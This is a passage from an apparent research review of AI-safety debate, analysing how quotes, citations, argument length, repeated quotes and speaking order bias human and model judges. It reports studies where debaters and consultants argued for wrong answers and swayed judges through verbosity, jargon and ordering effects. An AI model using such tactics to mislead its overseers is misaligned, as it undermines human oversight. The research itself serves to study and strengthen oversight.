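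The researchers then edited paragraphs to see what would raise their win rates, comparing each edit with a meaningless one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Stylistic edits that copied features people associate with credibility, such as scientific references, had a neutral or even negative effect. Adding a sentence at the beginning saying that the text was about the question helped substantially. That sentence contains no evidence, but it makes the paragraph look more relevant.

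The difference from the grading experiments may come from how much other text the judge had to go on. In the decimal example, the answer is one line long, so an added reference makes up most of the text. In a paragraph of several hundred words, a reference is a small detail. The tasks also differed, because a reference can reasonably count as a point of quality when a model is grading answers, but a model answering a question from two texts has to decide what is true. The hidden-passage judge's task is closer to the one that Wan and colleagues set, since it has only two opposing texts to go on. Their result gives some reason to expect that a mark or reference would have little effect on a model judge without explicit instructions, and Khan and colleagues' judge behaved this way under the first prompt. However, the models in both studies date from 2023, and training since then may have made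 models give more weight to sources.

Wan and colleagues also had the models rate how convincing each paragraph was, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so a model's ratings are a poor guide to which evidence changes its answer. The same caution applies when a debate judge's written reasoning says that it relied on the verified quotes. The relabelling test avoids this problem because it uses only the verdicts.

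Confidence can also fail to match the quality of the evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) measured how a language model's confidence responds to several kinds of evidence, including incomplete, irrelevant and unreliable evidence. The model's confidence did not properly reflect that evidence was unreliable, yet its answers became more accurate because it used that evidence to reach the right answer. An honest debater's miscopied quote is similar, since it has failed the check but still points towards the truth. A judge can be right to use such a quote and still be too confident. The experiment had no opponent to point out the evidence's weakness, so a debate judge might do better.

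A test on academic references suggests that it would be unwise to drop the marks and rely on a model judge to detect invented quotes itself. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models a list of 100 references, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and asked them to say which were valid. The models had web search and could reason step by step. On average they were right 38% of the time, worse than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. The best model, ERNIE, scored 56%. It caught all 50 invalid references but also called 88% of the valid ones fabricated.

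ERNIE's result is an extreme example of the drawback of strictness, because a debate judge that behaved this way would reject most of an honest debater's evidence. A debate judge would also have a harder task than these models because it cannot search for anything. The opposing debater could challenge suspicious quotes, but the judge would have to assess those challenges too. Software can easily check a quote against a known text, so there is little reason to leave that job to the judge.

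### Citations shown to people

Two studies from 2025 looked at how people respond to citations in chatbot answers. *Search Arena* analyses votes from a website where users compare answers from models that can search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209, statistically significant). If this is a log-odds coefficient, as is usual for votes between pairs, an answer that would otherwise win half the time would win about 55% of the time with one more unit on the study's measure of citations. The type of source also mattered, and citations to Wikipedia were associated with less favourable votes.

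Nobody assigned citations to answers at random, so these votes don't establish that the number of citations alone swayed people, though it may have. Models that retrieve more material from the web cite more sources, and they may also write better answers. Citation counts also varied with the type of question, from an average of 5.7 for factual lookups to 6.9 for recommendations. Users could follow the links, so some of their preference may reflect what they found there. They chose between two texts, as judges do in a debate, but neither text criticised the other's sources.

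*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on this point. It reports a randomised experiment with 303 people, recruited online in March 2024. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to at most three sentences. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed its web address when the reader hovered over it. Some people got the top Google results for the answer, while others got random addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

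| Citations per answer | Average trust (1 to 10) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44, but the difference between one and five was not significant. The effect was small, at less than a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation, which was more than two points. It is also less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten of them and some people are more trusting than others.

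Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their main regression, citations add 0.39 points, and 0.27 is subtracted if they are random, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives that difference a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance.

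The lower trust in answers with random citations is puzzling because random and relevant citations looked the same until the reader moved the mouse over one, and readers did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%). If the random addresses lowered trust only when somebody saw them, trust in those few answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the overall average by 0.27. It did not fall that far, since answers whose random citations readers had checked still averaged 7.55. Much of the gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of a visible citation than about its relevance.

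People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but this does not show that checking lowers trust. Participants chose which citations to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look. Ding and colleagues expected this correlation because they treat checking as a sign of distrust. They also counted a citation as checked if the mouse passed over its number, even if the reader never opened the page. This may help explain why 58% of people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw only one.

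When readers checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). So the benefit of a citation seems to disappear when a reader discovers that it is irrelevant, although there were few such cases. Discovering an irrelevant citation did not significantly change how people rated the chatbot's next few answers. If debate judges behave the same way, a debater caught with one bad quote might lose little more than the benefit of that quote.

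The experiment resembles consultancy more than debate, because the answers came from one source and nobody argued against it. In a debate, both sides usually have marked quotes, so a small general rise in trust would largely cancel out. It would matter mainly when only one debater has marked quotes, for example because the other's quotes failed the check or because the correct answer is hard to support with a quote.

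Lack of access to the source could weaken or strengthen the effect in a debate. Ding and colleagues' participants could check the citations, and may have trusted them partly for that reason. The hidden-passage judge cannot check and has to rely on the software and the opponent. The software's check is more reliable than a bracketed citation number, so some additional trust is justified. The opponent has read the story and has a reason to expose a misleading quote, which is a better safeguard than readers who checked the citations in one answer in ten. But this safeguard works only if the opponent notices the problem and the judge believes the opponent's explanation.

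## Does the amount of quoted text or argument sway the verdict?

A debater who writes more can usually fit in more quotes, so the number of quotes, the length of each quote and the length of the whole argument tend to rise together. A judge could react to any of these, so a win for a long argument full of quotes doesn't show which one mattered. The clearest result comes from Khan and colleagues, whose model judge favoured longer arguments when some debaters were allowed to write more than others. There is little evidence that the number of quotes alone sways a judge, and the best experiment on people was inconclusive about length.

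If only one side writes more, a judge with verbosity bias will lean towards that side whether or not it is right, but the bias largely cancels out when both do. The extra text may then help the judge by showing more of the story, or hurt by making the line that settles the question harder to find. An experiment that lengthens both sides can therefore measure whether more text makes judges more accurate, but not whether they prefer the longer argument.

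### The number and length of quotes

Khan and colleagues counted the quotes that debaters used on 400 questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. Within each family of models, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotes. Stronger debaters also tended to use longer quotes and were less likely to use the same quote twice.

The Claude models used the most quotes, but their quotes were short and they ranked below GPT-4-Turbo, so a high number of quotes is not enough to rank first. Across the team's model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had an Elo rating of 141, compared with 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4. At those ratings, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 59% of its debates against Claude 2.1.

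These are only correlations, so they don't show that long quotes persuade judges better than short ones. GPT-4-Turbo was better than the other models at many things, including copying text accurately and keeping to the requested length. It may have quoted at length because it was good at finding passages worth quoting, in which case it won because of the passages it chose rather than their length.

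Best-of-N selection gives a fairer comparison because both sides are the same model, one with selection and one without. But the stand-in judge rates whole drafts, so a draft with four verified quotes may beat one with two because of the extra quotes or because it is a better argument in other ways.

Arguments were limited to about 100 words, including quotes, so a debater who quoted 60 words had only about 40 left for its own claims. We therefore can't tell whether quoting more or arguing less made a debater more persuasive. The instructions also told debaters to keep introducing new quotes, so a model that followed instructions better would have quoted more for that reason alone.

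To separate these explanations, researchers could take a finished debate and remove a quote from one side, or cut a long quote down to its most important sentence. Even if judges did favour the side with more quotes, this would not necessarily be a mistake. A story often contains more support for the correct answer, so a longer list of relevant quotes is some evidence that an answer is right. Judges are biased if they also give credit for irrelevant or repeated quotes.

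### More quotation and less accurate judges

More quotation does not always help judges. When Michael and colleagues used people as the experts, consultancies contained more quotation than debates, but judges did worse in the consultancies. The table gives the averages for all four versions of the experiment. In each version, the experts together could write up to 1,500 characters per round, including up to 500 of quotation.

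| Session | New quoted characters per round | All characters per round | Share of quoted text that was a repeat | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 362 | 1,319 | 3% | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 402 | 1,004 | 2% | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 127 | 1,188 | 35% | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 169 | 926 | 26% | 80% |

Human consultants provided 11% more new quoted text per round than human debaters, yet their judges were ten percentage points less accurate. Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7 for debates, so their judges saw about 65% more of the story in total. New quotes made up roughly 40% of what consultants wrote and 27% of what debaters wrote.

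This doesn't mean that quotes harm judges. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. These consultants had no opponent to quote the lines they left out, so doubling the amount of quoted text may only make a one-sided case look more complete.

The totals are also misleading because judges decided when to stop. An unsure judge could ask for another round and see more quotes, so difficult sessions would tend to accumulate more quotes even if the quotes were helping. The extra rounds don't explain why consultants quoted more in each round, but judges' distrust of a lone consultant might.

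The GPT-4 sessions don't follow a simple rule either. GPT-4 consultants gave less than half as much new quotation as human consultants, but their judges were right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for judges of human consultants. The likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When a GPT-4 consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges rejected it 87% of the time. The accuracy figures for the two GPT-4 versions do not differ significantly from each other or from those for people, so the order of the four is weak evidence.

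### Repeated quotes

A repeated quote takes up space and gets highlighted again, but it gives the judge no new information. In debates between copies of GPT-4, 35% of the quoted text was a repeat, compared with 3% in debates between people. The GPT-4 debaters also quoted less. Including repeats, they quoted about 195 characters per round, roughly half as much as the human debaters.

The human judges in these sessions seem to have noticed. In feedback meetings, they often said that it was hard to get GPT-4 to provide new quotes from the story. They rated the quality of evidence from GPT-4 debaters at 2.2 on a five-point scale, against 2.5 for human debaters. The gap was wider for how well the debaters responded to each other's arguments, at 1.6 against 2.5. The GPT-4 debates conveyed almost no information per round by the researchers' measure, which compares the probability a judge assigned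 to the correct answer at the beginning and end of a debate.

Khan and colleagues tried to prevent repetition by telling debaters it gave them no advantage. The critics that helped some debaters revise their drafts also checked for repetition. It was still a common problem in the debates that human judges got wrong, but that could be because a debater who repeats a quote misses the chance to present a better one. Nobody has isolated the effect of repetition itself, for example by showing some judges a transcript with the repeated quote and others the same transcript without it.

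### What debaters learn about quoting

A debater trained by arguing before a judge will learn whatever wins. If the judge rewards sheer quantity, training should produce debaters that quote more and more, unless something prevents it.

Debaters in Anthropic's 2023 experiment had an unusually good opportunity to win by quoting more, because they could quote as much of the passage as they liked. The researchers trained versions of Claude 2 on debates in which the model wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the argument for the other. They rewarded the model for the argument the judge preferred and penalised it for the other, in proportion to the strength of the judge's preference. They planned to penalise or limit quoting if it increased dramatically, but never needed to. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant while the debaters' Elo ratings rose.

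The debaters seem to have improved by choosing better evidence. One of the researchers read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written each one, and thought the debaters were learning to find the best evidence and the best way to argue for an answer. This was a rough impression from a small sample, but it fits with the fact that the amount of quotation stayed steady. The debaters could have learned to quote more if that had been an easy way to win.

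There are other possible reasons why they didn't. Training was short, and the published results stop at step 50. The reward also included a second model's score for the general quality of the arguments, which may have discouraged long quotations, although the researchers later got similar results without it. In one version of the experiment, the judge was also trained on the correct answers. This could teach it to stop rewarding quantity, because both sides can supply it. A judge that isn't being trained might be easier to exploit.

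Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also trained debaters, by having copies of the same model debate each other about long texts. Model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. They found no such relationship for consultants, which were trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. Comparing the two, they found evidence that debate training encourages "stronger and more informative arguments".

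Verbosity bias does not easily explain the gain in accuracy. The debaters are copies of the same model and have the same habits, so if training had only made them wordier, the side with the wrong answer would have benefited as much as the side with the right one. However, accuracy could also rise because both sides reveal more of the source text, in which case the judge would be benefiting from more evidence rather than being biased towards it.

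### Longer arguments and model judges

Khan and colleagues discovered verbosity bias while trying to improve their debaters. Some debaters revised their arguments after a critic commented on them. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the critic had improved them or the judge just liked longer arguments.

To test whether argument length sways the verdict, researchers held a tournament on 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The six debaters were three versions each of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Debaters' ratings rose notably with the number of words. The researchers concluded that their model judges favour longer arguments even when these are of lower quality.

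The tournament shows that a debater could raise its Elo by writing more, but not that the judge was wrong to prefer longer arguments. A 300-word argument has room for more quotes and for answers to more of the opponent's claims, so the judge may have been reasonably favoring a better case some of the time. To isolate verbosity bias, the researchers would have needed to pad a 100-word argument to 300 words without adding evidence or reasoning, then test both versions against the same opponent.

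Whatever the cause, differences in length made it hard to compare debaters fairly, so the team set the limits of 70 to 150 words. They generated three candidates for each argument, and if too few were within the limits, they cut the overlong ones short and added a note saying so. If the cut fell inside a quote, the software closed the quote there so that it could still check the remaining words. A debater that wrote too much elsewhere could therefore lose the end of a quote, perhaps the part that mattered.

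The limits reduced differences in length but still allowed the longest argument to be more than twice as long as the shortest. GPT-4-Turbo generally stayed close to the requested 100 words, while other models varied more. Debaters who revised their work with a critic tended to write more than the rest, but they were less persuasive than those with best-of-N selection. Within the limits, selecting better arguments seems to have mattered more than writing a few dozen extra words.

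More text from both sides did not help model judges much. In a separate test with debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held up, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Model judges were generally most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo apparently had trouble following longer debates, which is a different problem from favoring whichever side wrote more.

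### Newer models do not all prefer length

GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and later models differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models that compared pairs of written answers. In 50 of the pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score is the share of these pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that never called a tie and chose the longer answer 72% of the time would score +0.44.

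Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. Claude's preference is the least certain part of this result, because with 50 pairs a score of −0.12 is a difference of only six, which could easily be chance unless the judge called most of the pairs ties. The large gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to explain by chance.

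Soumik also tested whether the models could recognise when a longer answer was better, using another 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five models preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs. Claude and GPT-4o therefore favoured complete answers and gave no extra credit for padding, rather than simply penalising length.

This tests verbosity bias more cleanly than the word-count tournament does, but it isn't a debate. Neither answer was written in reply to the other, so no opponent could point out that the longer one was mostly filler. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and all have successors. Still, a debate word limit designed around one judge may be unnecessary for a second and too loose for a third, so researchers who change the judge need to measure the new judge's length preference.

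### Longer arguments and human judges

Before they introduced word limits, Khan and colleagues also tested different argument lengths with human judges. In a trial that began on 30 November 2023, the judges read finished transcripts on 32 questions and made 578 judgements. Each argument had 80 to 110 words in the short version and 300 to 350 in the long version.

The researchers plotted the results but did not discuss the difference between the two lengths. They report that accuracy in debates of this kind ranged from 86% to 92% across all their human experiments. If that range covers the short and long versions separately, tripling the length changed accuracy by at most six points. A change of that size would be hard to detect, because the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points either way if the team divided the judgements evenly between the two lengths and between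 debate and consultancy.

Both debaters in a session had the same length limits, so this trial can't show whether people favour the longer side. It suggests only that human judges can do about as well with 100-word arguments as with arguments three times as long. This would make sense if debaters put the important quote in the short version and use the extra space in the longer one for less important quotes.

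Of the 16 judges who filled in the feedback form shortly before this trial, nine said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference. Seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. But an argument can feel easier to judge because it explains the story better, or because it makes one answer seem more certain than it is. The accuracy figures give no sign that longer arguments made the judges much more accurate.

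The team's next trial tested whether judges did better with debate only because the transcripts contained more text. It was the first of their human trials to equalise the total amount of text, by giving consultants twice as much space as each debater. Judges were still more accurate with debate, both in that trial of 318 judgements and in the main test, so the advantage of debate over consultancy does not depend on giving the judge more to read.

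### When one side gets an extra argument

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested what happens when only one side changes its style or adds material. The debates were about four short detective stories, including one about the theft of a diamond necklace at a party. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had found suspicious. The 369 participants read a debate but not the story, and chose which debater was accusing the culprit. The debates had no quotes marked as verified, unlike those in the hidden-passage task. Instead, the researchers gave the models that wrote the debates selected facts from the story and told them not to invent others.

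Each debate had six turns. Both sides first described the case without accusing anyone, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to include one of four manipulations and left the other four turns unchanged. They made two versions of each manipulation for each side, which gave 64 manipulated debates and, with the four ordinary ones, 68 in total.

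Each participant judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus for choosing correctly. They had to open the turns in order, and a timer prevented them from clicking straight through. The researchers collected 400 responses but excluded two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast. Of the rest, 297 judged a manipulated debate and 72 judged an ordinary one.

The table shows how far each manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

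| Manipulation | What the debater does | Shift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason, with facts and an explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early point as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
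| Fallacy | Relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Together, the four manipulations moved verdicts by 8.6 points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but none was significant alone. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect and came closest to significance, with p = 0.052 before correcting for the four tests and 0.209 after. Only 72 people saw the verbosity manipulation, so its true effect could be anything from none to more than 20 points. The differences between the four estimates are well within what chance would produce, so it would be wrong to conclude that verbosity works better than jargon.

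The verbosity manipulation lengthened the arguments by adding new facts and explaining why they mattered, not by padding. In the researchers' template, the ordinary accusation and reply had eight sentences between them, and the verbose version had twelve. In the necklace story, for instance, the main reason for suspecting a guest called Fiona is that her pointed heels would have left marks in the bedroom carpet. A second reason is that she had a purse to hide the necklace in and had visited the restroom, from which the necklace was visible on the bed.

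It may be reasonable for a judge to count the second reason, since two independent clues are usually better evidence than one. The researchers had also prepared a second reason for the other side but left it out, which the participants could not have known. In an ordinary debate, a side that offers one reason against its opponent's two may well have nothing more to offer. The experiment therefore supports giving both sides the same word limit, but it can't tell us whether judges would be persuaded by an argument that was merely long.

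The researchers also selected the debates in a way that probably made the effects larger. They first showed each manipulated debate to six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated and tested another version. The 8.6 points are thus the effect of manipulations that had already worked on a model, and a typical attempt at jargon or verbosity might do less. But training a debater against a model judge involves a similar selection, so the result is relevant to what such training might produce.

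The published verdicts of these six models allow a rough comparison. For each manipulation, there were 48 cases in which a model could switch because it had chosen the other side in the ordinary debate. The extra reason produced 25 switches, and jargon, which added no evidence, produced 23. Debates were included only if they caused at least one switch, so each manipulation was certain to produce at least 16. This rule may partly explain why the totals are similar, but there is no sign that the models found additional evidence much more persuasive than a change of vocabulary.

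These debates were also unusually hard. By the researchers' figures, participants identified the culprit in only about 52% of the manipulated debates, barely better than guessing. People who are nearly undecided are easier to push in either direction. In the main human test of the hidden-passage task, judges were right 88% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a push of the same strength would move only about 4% of verdicts in debates with that baseline accuracy. Verified quotes might reduce the effect further by giving judges firmer evidence to rely on, but nobody has tested this.

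Compared with the ordinary debates, the manipulations seem to have helped only side B, the debater who always spoke second. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of participants chose side A. The figure was slightly lower, 66.9%, when side A used a manipulation, and 49.7% when side B used one. The reported shift of 8.6 points is half the difference between the last two figures, so it does not depend directly on the ordinary debates. The ordinary group had only 72 people, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it leaves open whether extra material helps a debater who already has the advantage.

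## Does it matter which side comes first?

The side that spoke first won 61% of the verdicts in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, and it did almost as well when accusing an innocent suspect as when accusing the culprit. Order also affects language models, but several older ones favoured the side that came last. Researchers can cancel most of this effect by having judges see every debate in both orders. The size of the effect is harder to establish, especially in people, because few studies have changed only the order.

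### Listing order and speaking order

Position bias can come from the order in which the answers are listed for the judge, usually labeled A and B, or from the order in which the debaters speak.

Speaking order can matter for a good reason when debaters take turns, because the second can reply to the first. A judge who finds that reply convincing is not biased. When debaters write at the same time, neither can reply within the round, but one argument still appears above the other on the page, and a judge can favour the upper one just because of its position.

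Position bias can make a useless judge look perfect. Suppose a judge always picks the answer listed first, without reading the debate. If the right answer is always first, the judge scores 100%. If the judge sees every debate twice, once in each order, it is right exactly once per debate and scores 50%, the same as guessing. The table compares this judge with two others.

| Judge | Accuracy when the right answer is first | Accuracy when it is second | Accuracy over both orders |
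|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Leans towards A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Has no lean | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last two judges are equally accurate overall, so a researcher can find the lean only by looking at the two orders separately. The 30-point gap for the judge in the middle row means that at least 30 of every 100 verdicts changed with the order. The true number could be higher, because switches towards A and switches towards B cancel out in the gap. A judge can therefore have almost no lean and still reverse many of its verdicts. Some of the studies below measure the lean and others measure the reversals, which explains part of their disagreement.

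### Swapping the sides in the hidden-passage task

Khan and colleagues could swap the sides of a finished debate without running it again. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither replied to the other's argument from the same round. Their instructions did not include the letters A and B or the opponent's name, and each debater saw a copy of the transcript with its own arguments first.

Debater A always defended answer A and spoke first in each round, so swapping the answers changed their order in the list, their letters, and which one was defended first. A judge that changed its verdict might have been reacting to any of these changes.

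GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias of the judges in every format, perhaps because it guessed when it could not follow the arguments. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later chatbot training, always chose A regardless of the debate. This made it unsuitable for measuring confidence, which the researchers had considered because its probabilities would have been better calibrated.

GPT-4-Turbo was less biased but still reversed some verdicts when the sides traded places. Khan and colleagues expected its confidence to be near 50% in these cases, since a judge whose verdict depends on the order presumably has no firm view. Its average confidence did fall, but they report that in 25% of "the total cases" it was more than 98% confident even though it had reversed its decision.

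"The total cases" could mean all the cases the researchers tested or only the reversals. On the first reading, at least a quarter of the verdicts depended on order. When a judge reverses, it is right in only one of the two orders, so its accuracy over both orders could not exceed 87.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's 76% accuracy in debates is below that limit, which doesn't rule this reading out. The second reading fits better with the researchers' description of the bias as "less pronounced" in this model. They obtained these probabilities from a prompt that asked for a single letter, and a judge that reasons in writing first might reverse less often.

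The same paper is inconsistent about position bias in human judges. It twice calls this bias minimal, once in explicit contrast to the models, but its section on judge biases says that people and GPT-4-Turbo had a similar bias. Both statements could be roughly true if GPT-4-Turbo's bias was small too. The comparison is also rough, because it covers only 47 questions and the team ran a new debate for each position in the human trials. Any difference between the two positions therefore also reflects which debate happened to have better quotes.

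The order of the answers influenced people more when they saw only the question and the two answers, without a debate. This makes sense, since someone with no other basis for choosing may as well take the first option. The result also suggests that good evidence in the debate reduces the effect of order.

### A large first-speaker effect in people

Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. In the ordinary debates, where neither side used a manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 people judged these.

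The second speaker did not have the usual chance to reply, because the models were instructed not to answer the other side in their accusations, and in their rebuttals they responded to a fixed summary of the opponent's case. If the effect is real, it comes from the order in which people read the speeches.

The researchers say they balanced the speaking order so they could estimate its effect without confounding. The debater accusing the culprit spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, but the order never changed within a story. Comparing 63% with 41% therefore also compares two pairs of stories, one of which may have been harder.

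The table shows how often judges were right in each story, among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column is a rough check on difficulty. It gives the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes against the two suspects in the debate, cast by readers of the website where the stories first appeared, who had the full text.

| Story | Who spoke first | Debate judges who were right | Website votes against the culprit |
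|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | Culprit's accuser | 72% | 84% |
| The diamond necklace | Culprit's accuser | 66% | 53% |
| The stolen trophy | Innocent suspect's accuser | 51% | 86% |
| The missing briefcase | Innocent suspect's accuser | 29% | 58% |

Judges did best in the two stories where the culprit's accuser went first, as a first-speaker advantage would predict. But if order made no difference and the researchers had assigned it at random, the culprit's accuser would still have gone first in the two easiest stories one time in six, because there are only six ways to choose two stories out of four. The published result, p < .001, is much stronger because it treats 369 people as independent evidence. That is reasonable for conclusions about these four stories, but not about debates in general.

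The website votes suggest that difficulty doesn't explain everything. Readers found the two pairs about equally hard, with an average of 68% for the culprit-first pair and 72% for the other. The trophy story was the easiest for readers, but debate judges were right about it only about half the time. However, a debate includes only some of the story's facts, so a case that is obvious in the full text can become difficult if the debater leaves out the best clue.

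The six language models that screened these debates were right 43% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 63% when that debater spoke second, almost the reverse of the human result. These figures cover all 68 debates. So debates in which the culprit's accuser spoke second were not harder for every kind of judge. The models may have favoured the last speaker, or they may have found different clues convincing. All of these verdicts are based on the same four stories, so the models' results have the same weakness as the human ones.

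These participants probably favoured the first speaker, but four stories are too few to say by how much. The researchers could measure the effect by showing new participants the same speeches with the other side going first. The speeches would need little rewriting because the models never replied to each other's exact words.

Even a large effect here may not carry over to the hidden-passage task, where people were much more accurate and so probably harder to sway.

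### Older models and the last word

Two studies in 2024 found that GPT-4 favoured the last speaker when it judged debates. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, also separated speaking order from the order of the candidate verdicts in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose whichever verdict came second and, independently of that, the side that had spoken last.

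The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-4 on a second collection of debates, IQ2. They used 52 debates, 13 for each combination of which side spoke last and which side won. GPT-4 showed both biases again. The sample is small, but the side that spoke last had won exactly half the debates, so a judge's preference for the last speaker could not simply reflect that last speakers had won more often.

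Liu, Liu and He also found that the names of the options mattered, especially names that suggest a number or a sequence. The judge that always chose A in Khan and colleagues' tests may therefore have favored the letter rather than the first place in the list. A swap that moves the letter and the position together can't distinguish between the two.

*Debatrix* (2024) reports a more extreme case. In 66 competition debates, each with two opening and two closing teams, GPT-4 picked the team that spoke last 56 times and the other closing team 10 times. The last team has the advantage of hearing everyone else first, but that can hardly explain why GPT-4 never picked an opening team.

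The researchers' own system, also called Debatrix, has the model analyse the speeches one at a time, in order, before it decides. Its verdicts were split much more evenly, with 34 for the opening teams and 32 for the closing teams. An even split suggests that the judge is not just rewarding the last speaker, but it does not prove that the individual verdicts are right.

Position can also affect how well a model ranks an argument. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of all the arguments in a debate with rankings from a formal method. Given plain instructions, the models performed differently depending on how early or late an argument appeared. The researchers suggest that later arguments may be easier to place because the model has already processed more of the debate. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the variation.

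### Recent models

Some later models show almost no preference for either position. Soumik gave pairs of identical answers to five models from 2024 and 2025 and let them call a tie. The shares of verdicts for the first and second answers differed by at most four percentage points, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in these models.

Identical answers are an unusually easy test, though, because a model only has to notice that the two texts are the same. A debate judge has to choose between different arguments and usually cannot call a tie. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges always chose A on tasks that compared two answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of spoken replies from AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a small bias, favouring the reply in the top position by 4.7 percentage points, while people showed only a minimal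 preference.

Judges change their verdicts more often than these small leans suggest. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge gave the same verdict when the order of two written answers was swapped. DeepSeek-V3, working alone, gave the same verdict on 82% of the pairs from a set of 480 and changed it on the other 18%. The judges scored each answer and could declare a tie, so some of the changes were between a tie and a win rather than from one answer to the other.

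Adding a second model to argue with the judge made the judge less consistent in every pairing the researchers tested. The judge gives a verdict, the second model responds as a critic, and the judge decides whether to change the verdict. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge and another copy of it was the critic, consistency fell from 82% to about 72% after one round, and two more rounds did not restore it.

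Discussion with a critic may have made the judge's verdicts less stable in general without increasing its position bias. Consistency fell by similar amounts in the tests for other biases, including one in which the only change was to have the judge reason through the task before reading the answers. A judge that a critic can easily persuade to change its verdict will be less consistent in any test.

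Ma and colleagues got better results when several models judged separately and another model drew a conclusion from their judgements. When GPT-4o-mini drew the conclusion from a pool of four models, consistency was 85% on the second dataset, compared with 79% for GPT-4o-mini alone. Pools of two models tended to do slightly worse than a single judge. Adding a critic could also help if the critic was unaffected by order. After three rounds with a version of Qwen altered to remove position bias, GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 83% of the first dataset, up from 79% alone. With a copy of itself as critic, its consistency fell to 65%.

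### Judging both orders

Khan and colleagues recommend having a model judge read every debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time. This is enough for measuring accuracy, because a preference for one position helps the right answer in one order and hurts it in the other. The judge that leans towards A in the first table still makes its mistakes, but the lean can no longer inflate its score.

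One way to get a single verdict per debate is to average the probabilities from the two readings. If a judge is 98% sure of whichever answer is labeled A, each answer gets 98% in one order and 2% in the other. The average is 50%, which is fair because the judge's view depends entirely on the order.

Another way is to declare a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. Soumik tested this on two benchmarks, with opposite results. On ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, where people sometimes call a tie themselves, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human judges from 63.5% to 68.2%. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it lowered the accuracy of all five models, and GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie is always wrong on that set, so the rule discarded verdicts that were right in one of the two orders. The hidden-passage task also has exactly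 one right answer, so the rule would lower accuracy there too if researchers counted ties as errors.

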